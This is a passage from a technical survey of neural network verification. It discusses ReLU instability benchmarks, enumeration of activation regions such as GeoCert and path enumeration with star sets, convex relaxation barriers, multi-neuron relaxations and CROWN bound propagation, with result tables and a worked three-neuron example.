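Here p and q are positive scaling factors. If t is above c, then A/p = t − c and B = 0. If t is below c, then A = 0 and B/q = c − t. Either way, the last neuron receives t and outputs ReLU(t), as the original neuron did. But A and B both switch at t = c, so they are unstable.

In the three-neuron network at r = 1, the first neuron has pre-activation x1 + 3 and is stable. With c = 3 and both factors equal to 1, ReLUSplitter would replace it with ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1) and a neuron that adds 3 to their difference. This raises the number of unstable neurons from 2 to 4 and the number of conceivable patterns from 4 to 16, although only 6 occur. The triangle bound on the margin falls from −0.5 to −1, while the true minimum remains 0.5.

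ReLUSplitter also makes the network larger, and the added size alone could slow verification. To control for this, Li and Nguyen built networks of the same size and structure in which the replacement neurons stay stable, using the identity ReLU(at) + ReLU((1 − a)t) = ReLU(t) for any a between 0 and 1.

They started with problems the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and tripled the time limit for the altered versions. The table shows the added time as a multiple of the original time, so a value of 1 means verification took twice as long. ResNets are networks with connections that skip layers. NeuralSAT combines branch-and-bound with techniques from SAT solvers, and nnenum enumerates activation regions geometrically.

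| Networks | Verifier | Control, mean | ReLUSplitter, mean | ReLUSplitter, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
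| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

The control networks usually took about as long as the originals, so size explains little of the slowdown. Instability therefore slows verification, but very unevenly. The medians are mostly low because many problems were trivial and spent most of their running time on start-up. Harder problems slowed down much more. Of 55 altered CIFAR-10 problems that had timed out, only seven were solved with a 20-minute limit.

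The experiment does not show how much of the slowdown comes from extra case splits and how much from looser bounds, because destabilising a neuron causes both. Li and Nguyen also choose the scaling factors at random and point out that scaling can itself loosen some relaxations. α,β-CROWN timed out on some ResNet controls, although it quickly solved both the original and the destabilised versions. Ladner and colleagues list a ReLUSplitter benchmark among those in the 2026 verification competition.

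Verification can also be hard for reasons other than unstable neurons. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 problems constructed to be robust and on two existing benchmarks. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. In one family of problems, the margin had practically the same gradient at every sampled input, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser.

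Results also depend on the verifier. In another family of problems, unstable neurons are arranged in pairs so that each pair always has at least one active neuron. The verifier PyRAT solved all 14 of these problems, averaging 21 seconds each, while NeuralSAT solved six and averaged 510 seconds, including timeouts.

### The objection that it is a different network

Retraining or replacing neurons makes verification easier by changing what the verifier has to prove. The resulting proof says nothing about the original network, and the new one may be worse. The largest loss that Xiao and colleagues report is on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255:

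| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unstable neurons | 665.9 | 54.2 |
| Correct on unaltered images | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Correct under a gradient attack | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Proved robust | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The penalty nearly tripled the share of images proved robust, but the network may not have become more robust. The verifier's counterexamples show that the new network is robust on at most 22.74% of the images. The old network's true share could be anywhere from 7.09% to 31.28%. The new network is better for users who need proofs, and the old one is better for those who mainly need correct answers on unaltered images.

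Neither was the best available choice. Xiao and colleagues cite a certifiably trained network that classified 54.20% of unaltered images correctly and was proved robust on 35.20%, although at a slightly smaller radius and on only 500 images.

The usual reply is that developers choose a network's weights, so they can take verification into account from the start. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, lists two ways to scale up exact methods, building better solvers and training networks that are easier to verify. This reply is strongest where the loss of accuracy is small, as on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues suspect that most networks are larger than their task requires and can therefore do without some unstable neurons. When Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy, the consistency method still had the largest share of images proved robust.

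The reply doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without changing its function. They can still remove stable neurons exactly, as Zhong and colleagues do, or use a verifier that finds more stable neurons during its search.

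## From 2019: enumerating activation regions one after another

Even when the network cannot be changed, a verifier can save work by visiting only the activation patterns that occur. Branch-and-bound fixes neurons one at a time, and when a bound fails, it often goes on to consider combinations that no input produces. Enumeration methods find the activation regions that overlap the input box and solve the easy linear problem on each. Some start in the region around the given input and move into neighbouring regions. Others pass the whole box through the network and split it wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive.

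### Growing a ball until the label changes

In *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) introduced GeoCert, which computes the exact distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. They proved that where two activation regions meet, the shared part is a face of both. For almost all choices of weights, crossing a shared face into a neighbouring region switches exactly one neuron.

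GeoCert keeps a queue of faces and decision boundaries (places where a margin is zero), ordered by their distance from the input:

1. Open the region that contains the input, and add its faces and any decision boundary inside it to the queue.
2. Take the nearest item from the queue.
3. If it is a face, open the region on the other side, add that region's faces and decision boundary, and return to step 2.
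4. If it is a decision boundary, return its distance.

Each distance takes a linear program in the maximum norm. For ordinary Euclidean distance it takes a quadratic program, which is slower.

In the three-neuron network, the two diagonals through the origin separate four regions: right, top, left and bottom. All four meet at the origin, but the right and left regions share only that point, so GeoCert has to go from one to the other through the top or the bottom. If the input is the origin, the faces between the regions are all at distance 0, so GeoCert opens all four regions before the ball can grow. It then finds four decision boundaries at distance 1.5 and returns 1.5. It never reaches the three regions beyond x1 = −3.

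From the input (0.8, 0), the search is shorter. The right region contributes two faces at distance 0.4 and a decision boundary at 0.7.

| Nearest item | Distance | What GeoCert does |
|---|---|---|
| Face between right and top | 0.4 | Opens the top region and adds its face with the left region (0.8) and its decision boundary (1.5) |
| Face between right and bottom | 0.4 | Opens the bottom region and adds items at the same two distances |
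| Decision boundary x1 = 1.5 | 0.7 | Returns 0.7 |

The answer is exact because a straight line from the input to any unopened region must leave the opened regions through a face in the queue. That face is at least as close to the input as any point beyond it on the line, so once a decision boundary reaches the front of the queue, no closer one exists.

Jordan and colleagues also describe a better order for the queue. They divide each point's margin by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change, then add the result to the point's distance, since the label cannot change within that extra distance. In the example, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The two faces at 0.4 therefore move back to 0.4 + 1.1/2 = 0.95, the decision boundary stays at 0.7, and GeoCert finishes after opening one region.

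On two networks that distinguish ones from sevens, with 40 and 70 ReLUs, GeoCert took on average 4.0 and 1.3 seconds per image in the maximum norm. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues found the same distances in 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. GeoCert is more useful when time runs out, because by then it has proved robustness up to some radius. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had proved a larger radius for every image. This comparison favored GeoCert, because the mixed-integer verifier could report only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

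### Measuring distances to whole hyperplanes

In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) check robustness within a fixed radius r and replace GeoCert's optimisation problems with a formula for the distance to the entire hyperplane that contains a face. Each distance takes little more than a dot product to compute, and a graphics processor can compute many at once.

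The hyperplane is never further away than the face, so the search misses no region within the radius, but it may open some regions unnecessarily. For example, from (0.8, 0) with r = 0.6, the face between the top and left regions is 0.8 away, so GeoCert would ignore it. The line containing that face is only 0.4 away, so the faster method opens the left region too.

Decision boundaries cause a more serious problem. For example, a network with one input and two ReLUs can have the margin |x − 1| + 0.2, which is never below 0.2, so the network is robust everywhere. If the search starts from x = 0 with r = 2, the first region's formula for the margin is 1.2 − x, which reaches zero at x = 1.2. But that point lies in the next region, where the true margin is 0.4. The method returns "unknown" because it does not check whether another point on the extended boundary lies inside the first region, which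 would take a constraint solver. Its "robust" answers are always correct and its counterexamples are always real, but it is not complete.

Fromherz and colleagues found that continuing the search after an inconclusive boundary roughly halved the number of unknown results, because the search often found a real counterexample in another region. The table gives their results on 100 images per network, with a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and a limit of two minutes per image. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing.

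| Network | Median time, projections | Unknown | Timeouts | Median time, GeoCert | Timeouts, GeoCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 s | 4 | 1 | 11 s | 9 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.17 s | 5 | 7 | 79 s | 42 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.4 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 80 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.7 s | 3 | 37 | over 120 s | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 0.057 s | 7 | 0 | over 120 s | 50 |

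The last network has by far the most neurons but was among the fastest to verify. Its training pushed both the decision boundaries and the borders between regions away from the training images, which left few regions to visit.

The advantage is smaller in the maximum norm. With r = 0.01, the projection method left between 5 and 12 of 100 images undecided on each of six networks. ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds first and calls a mixed-integer solver if the bounds are inconclusive, decided every image, with median times between 0.02 and 2.1 seconds.

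### Searching layer by layer

GeoCert treats all neurons alike, although the later layers of a network only subdivide the coarse regions that the first layer forms. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) presents LayerCert, a method that uses this hierarchy. Its queue contains partial patterns, which fix only the neurons up to some layer. When LayerCert takes a partial pattern from the front of the queue, it adds the patterns that differ in one neuron of the last fixed layer, and also extends the pattern by one layer at the nearest point.

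This saves work because the optimisation problems for early layers have fewer constraints, and many small regions share their results. Lim and colleagues prove that, apart from ties in distance, LayerCert never solves more optimisation problems than GeoCert when both order the queue by distance. If interval arithmetic shows that the margin stays positive throughout the coarse region defined by a partial pattern, the verifier can also skip every smaller region inside it. Linear bounds can exclude part of the ball before the search begins.

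The table gives averages over 100 images of ones and sevens, with distances measured in the maximum norm. Lim and colleagues stopped each search after 30 minutes or once it had proved a radius of 0.3.

| Network | GeoCert | LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 488 programs, 23 s | 228 programs, 8.6 s | 117 programs, 5.8 s |
| 3 layers of 20 | 3,298 programs, 212 s | 1,618 programs, 63 s | 613 programs, 23 s |
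| 5 layers of 20 | 82 programs, 9.5 s | 44 programs, 3.4 s | 30 programs, 2.1 s |
| 3 layers of 30 | 867 programs, 89 s | 440 programs, 26 s | 184 programs, 9.7 s |

The network with five layers of 20 neurons needed far fewer programs than the one with three layers, so a network's size alone is evidently a poor predictor of how many activation regions surround an image.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) also works layer by layer, but visits every region in a given box instead of going in order of distance. It first checks which of a layer's neurons have hyperplanes that cut the box, then switches only those neurons. It repeats the check inside each coarse region, where more neurons may be stable. A linear program then tests whether each candidate neighbour exists.

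One of their networks, with two inputs and 20 neurons in one layer, has 91 regions on the full input square and eight in a small box inside it. Visiting all the regions also lets the verifier check properties other than robustness, such as whether the output always rises with a particular input. The slope is constant on each region, so the verifier only needs to check its sign once per region.

### Pushing a set through the network

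Path enumeration, as described in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020), runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once. The verifier applies a layer's weights to the set, then goes through the neurons in turn. If a neuron's pre-activation is never negative on the set, the verifier leaves that coordinate unchanged. If it is never positive, the verifier zeroes the coordinate. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the set in two where the pre-activation is zero, zeroes the coordinate in the negative part, and continues with both parts. Each set that reaches the output belongs to one activation pattern, or path.

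This requires a way of storing sets that makes these operations cheap. A star set consists of all points

c + Gα, where α satisfies the linear inequalities P.

Here c is a vector, G is a matrix, and α initially stands for the network's input. The operations work as follows:

- To apply weights A and biases b, the verifier replaces c with Ac + b and G with AG. P stays the same.
- To cut the set, it rewrites the new condition in terms of α and adds it to P.
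- To find a neuron's range, it solves two linear programs over P.

A polyhedron stored only as inequalities on the neuron values is much harder to multiply by a weight matrix than a star set is. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool of that name, reports that exact enumeration ran much faster with star sets than with such polyhedra.

For the three-neuron network at r = 1, α is (x1, x2) and P describes the square. After the first layer's weights are applied, the star set contains the points (x1 + 3, x1 + x2, x1 − x2).

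| Neuron | Range | What happens | Sets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to 4 | No change | 1 |
| Second | −2 to 2 | Cut along x1 + x2 = 0 | 2 |
| Third | −2 to 2 in both halves | Cut along x1 − x2 = 0 | 4 |

The four final sets correspond to triangles in the input square that meet at the origin. The smallest margin on each is 0.5, which proves robustness. At r = 1.6, every triangle contains a counterexample, so a depth-first verifier, which follows one path to the end before starting the next, can stop after the first path. Bak and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first search on 180 problems, covering the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks. With ten minutes per problem, depth-first search solved about 120 and breadth-first search about 90. The difference came mainly from problems with counterexamples.

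### Over-approximating before cutting

A verifier can avoid many of the linear programs by enclosing each star set in a simpler set. Bak and colleagues use a zonotope, which has the same c and G but lets α range over a box. Finding a neuron's range on a zonotope takes only a sum. If that range has a single sign, the star set needs no cut, because it lies inside the zonotope. Otherwise, the verifier solves linear programs. It also keeps one known point of the star set. If the neuron is positive at that point, the verifier only has to compute the neuron's lower limit.

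A zonotope cannot represent a cut exactly, so after each cut the verifier tries to shrink its box. In the example, the right-hand triangle satisfies x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Together these imply x1 ≥ 0, which halves the box, but neither condition alone shrinks it. Finding the smallest box takes two linear programs per input. Considering only the newest cut takes less computation and was faster on ACAS Xu, although it would miss the reduction here.

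Zonotopes and known points raised the number of problems solved from about 120 to about 145. With further improvements and 12 parallel threads, Bak and colleagues solved all 180. On the ninth ACAS Xu property, which took Reluplex 28 hours, their program explored 338,600 paths. NNV explored the same number but took about 150 times as long. The seventh property, on which Reluplex timed out, covers the entire input space. The program explored hundreds of millions of paths before finding a violation.

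These savings reduce the computation for each path, but not the number of paths. The first ACAS Xu property limits a score to 1,500, and on one of the networks that score is always below 1. Path enumeration still visits every region, while the branch-and-bound verifier Neurify proves the property quickly with a coarse bound.

An over-approximation of the output can avoid this. At an undecided neuron, the verifier adds a variable for the neuron's output and constrains it with the triangle relaxation, instead of cutting the star set. One star set then covers all the paths. In the three-neuron network, this proves robustness at r = 0.7. At r = 1 it fails, and the verifier has to return to the exact set and cut.

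Without the option of cutting, the approximation solved only 68 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems. Exact enumeration was also fast on those 68, and the largest difference was 1.2 seconds for the approximation against 3.1 for exact enumeration. On the third property, *NNV* reports that approximate star sets settled 29 of the 45 networks in 52 seconds, while exact star sets settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds.

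nnenum, the tool that contains Bak and colleagues' program, combines several levels of over-approximation with exact star sets and remains complete. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), its developers have since added linear bound propagation alongside zonotopes. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) applies path enumeration to a different question, whether two networks behave alike.

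### Why few inputs suit enumeration

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and controllers for vehicles often have similarly few. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) enumerates regions to verify barrier functions, which assign a number to each state of a controlled system. The controller must keep the system out of states with a negative number, so wherever the number is zero, it must have some action that keeps the number from falling.

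When the barrier function is a ReLU network, this condition only concerns regions that the network's zero level passes through. SEEV finds the first such region on a line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then switches one neuron at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region exists and the zero level passes through it. Finally, it checks the condition on each region found and at the places where several of them meet.

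| System | Inputs | Network | Regions at the zero level | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test system | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 1 layer of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Eight-dimensional test system | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

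The first network has 1,024 neurons but only 15 regions to check, while the spacecraft network has 32 neurons and thousands of regions. Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of regions during training by penalizing differences between the activation patterns of nearby points at the zero level. Verification of a spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons timed out without the penalty. A weak penalty left 204,175 regions, and a strong one left 13,930.

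Having few inputs helps because it keeps the possible number of regions far below the number of conceivable patterns. For images, this limit mostly disappears, and the linear programs are also larger because α has one coordinate for each input that can vary.

Enumeration can still succeed on images if few regions intersect the neighbourhood. Fromherz and colleagues decided robustness for all 100 images on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues, with a median time of 0.058 seconds. However, the network classified only 27% of the images both correctly and robustly.

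On ordinarily trained networks, the number of regions visited is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier with layers of 40 and 20 neurons on 50 images. At r = 0.05, they found many counterexamples in the first region, but for some images they had to visit more than 10,000 regions to find one.

Exact enumeration cannot stop early when proving robustness, because it has to visit every region that meets the box. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues often avoided this on MNIST, where good bounds were enough to decide many images without any search.

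## From 2019: how far bounds can go without case splits

Good bounds can settle many images without a search, but even better bounds cannot replace case splits altogether. Bounds that relax each neuron separately can only get so tight, whichever solver computes them, and relaxations that treat many neurons together have a similar limit.

### One limit for many verifiers

By 2019, researchers had built many incomplete verifiers that relax neurons one at a time. Some, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, carry linear bounds through the network. Others use a dual method, which replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it, weighted by a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the method searches for the choice that gives the highest one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural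 Networks*, put these verifiers into one framework and proved that none can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron.

Methods that propagate linear bounds use a single line as the lower bound of each ReLU, whereas the triangle relaxation has two lower sides, so they solve a looser version of the same linear program.

The best bound from a dual method is also the minimum of the linear program, even when one applies the method to the original problem, with true ReLUs instead of the linear program's triangles. Once penalties replace the constraints, the problem separates into one small problem per neuron, which is to minimise a linear function over the neuron's bent line. A linear function has the same minimum over the bent line as over the triangle around it.

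In the three-neuron network, that minimum is 1.5 − 2r. The limits of −2r and 2r on the two unstable neurons are already exact, so they cannot be tightened. No verifier in this framework can prove robustness for r between 0.75 and 1.5 without splitting, although the network is robust for those values.

In deeper networks the error tends to build up from layer to layer, because loose limits in one layer lead to larger triangles in the next. For example, if the margin f feeds another ReLU at r = 1, that neuron is stable, but the linear program's limits of −0.5 and 1.5 make it look unstable. It therefore gets a triangle, which allows an output of 0.75 where the pre-activation is 0.5.

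### Measuring the gap

Salman and colleagues then measured how much solving the linear program exactly would improve on faster methods. This takes two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, plus one for every rival label. They solved roughly 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years.

The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The mixed-integer verifier ran for at most an hour per image, and the table gives a range where it timed out on some images.

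| Training | r | Images that are not robust (mixed-integer verifier) | Not proved robust by the linear program | Not proved robust by a cheap dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network at r = 0.1, solving the linear program exactly reduced the share of undecided or vulnerable images by ten percentage points. That share was still at least 27 points above the true share of vulnerable images. The gap was much smaller for the certified network, whose training had lowered this kind of bound.

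In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest radius that the linear program could certify with the smallest radius at which a gradient attack succeeded. The table shows the median percentage, over ten MNIST images, by which the certified radius fell short of the attack radius.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
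| 2 layers of 100 | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| 9 layers of 500 | 63% | 79% | no result |

The gap grew with both depth and width, as expected if errors build up. Part of the gap may be due to the attack, which can miss adversarial examples at smaller radii, and the sample was only ten images. The pattern was less regular for convolutional networks, where doubling the number of convolutional layers raised the gap from 55% to 79% after ordinary training but left it at 36% after adversarial training.

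### Relaxing neurons together

The triangle bound fails in the example because it ignores how the two unstable neurons, with outputs P and Q, depend on each other.

The pre-activations p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2 each range from −2r to 2r, but they cannot both be large. If p = 2r, then x1 = x2 = r and q = 0. The possible pairs (p, q) fill the diamond |p| + |q| ≤ 2r, which has half the area of the square allowed by the separate limits. The two axes cut this diamond into four triangles, one for each activation pattern. Both ReLUs are linear on each triangle, so the triangles' corners determine the joint convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of p, q, P and Q.

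| p | q | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2r | 0 | 2r | 0 |
| 0 | 2r | 0 | 2r |
| −2r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2r | 0 | 0 |

All five rows satisfy P + Q ≤ (p + q)/2 + r, so the whole hull does. Since (p + q)/2 = x1, it follows that

f ≥ (x1 + 3) − (x1 + r) − 1.5 = 1.5 − r.

This is the exact minimum, so one linear program proves robustness for every r below 1.5, while the triangle relaxation proves it only for r below 0.75. The hull still contains impossible values, such as P = r and Q = 0 at the origin, but none of them lowers the minimum.

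At r = 1, branch-and-bound needed seven linear programs for this network and about two million for ten copies of it. With one joint inequality per copy, a single linear program settles all ten.

The improvement depends on the diamond shape. Salman and colleagues prove that if a layer's pre-activations can vary independently within their limits, the layer's joint hull is just the separate triangles combined. Joint relaxations therefore help only where pre-activations are correlated.

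In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced the first verifier of this kind, k-ReLU, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. It relaxes up to k unstable neurons of a layer jointly. A group of k neurons can have 2^k patterns, so the groups have to be small. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), groups of three made the volume of the relaxation at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than with DeepPoly. On one network, k-ReLU certified 506 neighbourhoods, compared with 316 for a verifier based on single-neuron relaxation.

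*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) improves on the triangle relaxation without grouping neurons, by relaxing each neuron together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In experiments, its fast version outperformed the best possible triangle-based verifier. For the second neuron of the example, the new relaxation gives P ≤ x1 + r and P ≤ x2 + r, while the triangle gives only the average of these two bounds. But the relaxation still allows both neurons to output r at the origin, so the bound on the margin remains 1.5 − 2r.

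### A barrier for joint relaxations too

If a network has only one hidden layer, the joint hull of that whole layer gives the exact minimum of the margin. Computing the hull can be very slow, since the NP-hardness construction of Sälzer and Lange also uses a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even unlimited computing time for each layer is not enough to guarantee the exact minimum.

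Their theorem concerns the strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which computes the convex hull of the possible inputs and outputs of all the layer's neurons jointly. For any box of inputs, or any other convex polytope with more than one point, and any number T, there is a ReLU network for which this relaxation's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

The proof constructs such a network. In its simplest form it has one input x between −1 and 1, and its first layer outputs u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u, v) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and moves in a straight line to (2, 1). Because the path bends, its convex hull contains points that no input produces, such as (1, 1/2), halfway between the two ends. The rest of the network computes

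f = 2T|u − 1| + 2T|v − 1/2|,

where each absolute value takes two ReLUs. On the path, f is never below T. At (1, 1/2), however, f is 0. Once the first layer's relaxation has admitted this point, constraints on later layers cannot exclude it, because they have to be valid for every point they receive. The lower bound is therefore at most 0. Grouping neurons in the first layer does not help, since only one of them is unstable.

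A relaxation that covered both parts of this network at once would be exact. To prevent this, Mao and colleagues separate the two parts with layers that copy their inputs unchanged. If a relaxation covers half of a network's layers at a time, roughly doubling the number of layers is enough to keep it from covering both parts together. Adding enough layers works for any fixed fraction below one. A relaxation that covers the whole network is exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem.

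Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-verification program, and extended the result to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The theorem shows that hard cases exist for every relaxation of this kind, but not how common they are among trained networks, which rarely contain long runs of copying layers.

### How splitting restores exactness

In the one-input network, a single case split is enough. If the neuron that computes v is inactive, the path runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0). If it is active, the path runs straight from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Because each half is straight, relaxing it adds no false points, and even the triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum T in both halves.

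More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that their layerwise relaxation is exact if the verifier partitions the input set into convex pieces that stay convex after every layer. Activation regions always qualify, because the network is linear on each of them. Larger pieces can also qualify, so the verifier can sometimes stop splitting while some neurons are still unstable.

Their example is a network that outputs the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1. For two inputs it uses the identity

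max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2),

and it adds further inputs one at a time in the same way. The triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5 for two inputs, while a joint relaxation gives the correct limit of 1. With d inputs, branch-and-bound with single-neuron relaxations has to examine all 2^(d − 1) activation patterns to obtain exact bounds, while the joint relaxation needs no split. The comparison is less favourable to joint relaxations in ordinary robustness queries, where a verifier can discard a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive, even if the bound is not exact.

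Adding neurons can also restore exactness. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of the network's output y. Mao and colleagues append neurons that compute

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which equals y whenever y lies between m and n, so the network's function on the input set does not change. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and a joint relaxation captures this. Its bounds on the new output are exactly m and n, however loose its bounds on y were.

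The number of added neurons is polynomial (two ReLUs per output in this construction), but choosing their constants requires already knowing the answer, so the result is not a verification method. It does show that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that a joint relaxation bounds exactly. Single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound any network that computes even the maximum of two inputs.

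### Joint bounds for a few neurons

An exact verifier can still use joint relaxations to shorten its search, for example by adding joint inequalities as cutting planes while it splits. The difficulty is that computing them for every neuron takes a lot of time. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons, before the first split. Their version of Marabou proceeds as follows:

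1. Compute limits for all neurons with DeepPoly.
2. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from one for choosing case splits. Select the best two or three from the layer with the highest total score.
3. Set up inequalities that combine the selected neurons' outputs and pre-activations, with the constant still open. Each type of inequality has 4 sign combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why the method stops at three.
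4. For each inequality, compute a valid constant for every combination of active and inactive neurons, and keep the weakest.
5. Tighten the limits throughout the network with linear programs that include the new inequalities.

The program repeats these steps up to ten times, then starts the search and uses only DeepPoly from there on.

In the three-neuron network, one of the inequalities would be P + Q − (p + q)/2 ≤ c. In the four activation patterns, the left side equals x1, x2, −x2 and −x1. None of these exceeds r, so c = r, which gives the same inequality that gave the exact minimum above.

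Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries about six MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Joint bounds for 2 or 3 neurons | Joint bounds for nearly all neurons |
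|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Partial joint bounds solved 49% more queries than DeepPoly alone. The average time per solved query fell by 17%, from 751 to 619 seconds, even though the new method also solved harder queries. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy queries because the extra bounds were unnecessary.

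The size of the gain for ordinary ReLU classifiers is uncertain because none of the six networks uses only ReLUs. Almost two thirds of the additional solved queries came from the eight-layer network, and Shmuel and Katz tested four of the networks on only one image each. They leave comparisons with k-ReLU and GPU-based verifiers to future work.

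## From 2021: fast bound propagation and the choice of splits

Joint relaxations tighten each bound but take longer to compute. A verifier can instead compute simple bounds quickly, which leaves time for many more case splits. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2021 and again in 2026, does this on graphics processors (GPUs).

### Replacing each ReLU with a line

CROWN, a method from 2018, computes a lower bound on the margin by working backwards from the output. At each stage, the bound is a linear function of one layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each output with a linear bound in terms of the neuron's pre-activation, then replaces each pre-activation with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Once only the inputs remain, CROWN computes the bound's minimum over the box directly from the coefficients.

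For a neuron with pre-activation t, output z and limits l and u, the line depends on how z enters the bound:

- If the neuron is stable, the line is exact, either z = t or z = 0.
- If it is unstable and z has a negative coefficient, a large z is the worst case. CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle, z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).
- If it is unstable and z has a positive coefficient, CROWN uses a line through the origin, z ≥ αt, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

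In the three-neuron network at r = 1, let N, P and Q be the outputs, and let p = x1 + x2 and q = x1 − x2 be the pre-activations of the second and third neurons. The pass has three steps:

1. The margin is f = N − P − Q − 1.5.
2. The first neuron is stable, so N = x1 + 3. The other two have coefficient −1 and limits −2 and 2, so P ≤ p/2 + 1 and Q ≤ q/2 + 1. This gives f ≥ x1 + 3 − p/2 − q/2 − 3.5.
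3. Since p/2 + q/2 = x1, the inputs cancel and f ≥ −0.5.

This equals the triangle bound, but the verifier computes it without solving a linear program. It finds each pre-activation's limits l and u with the same kind of pass, treating that pre-activation as the network's output.

### Adjustable slopes

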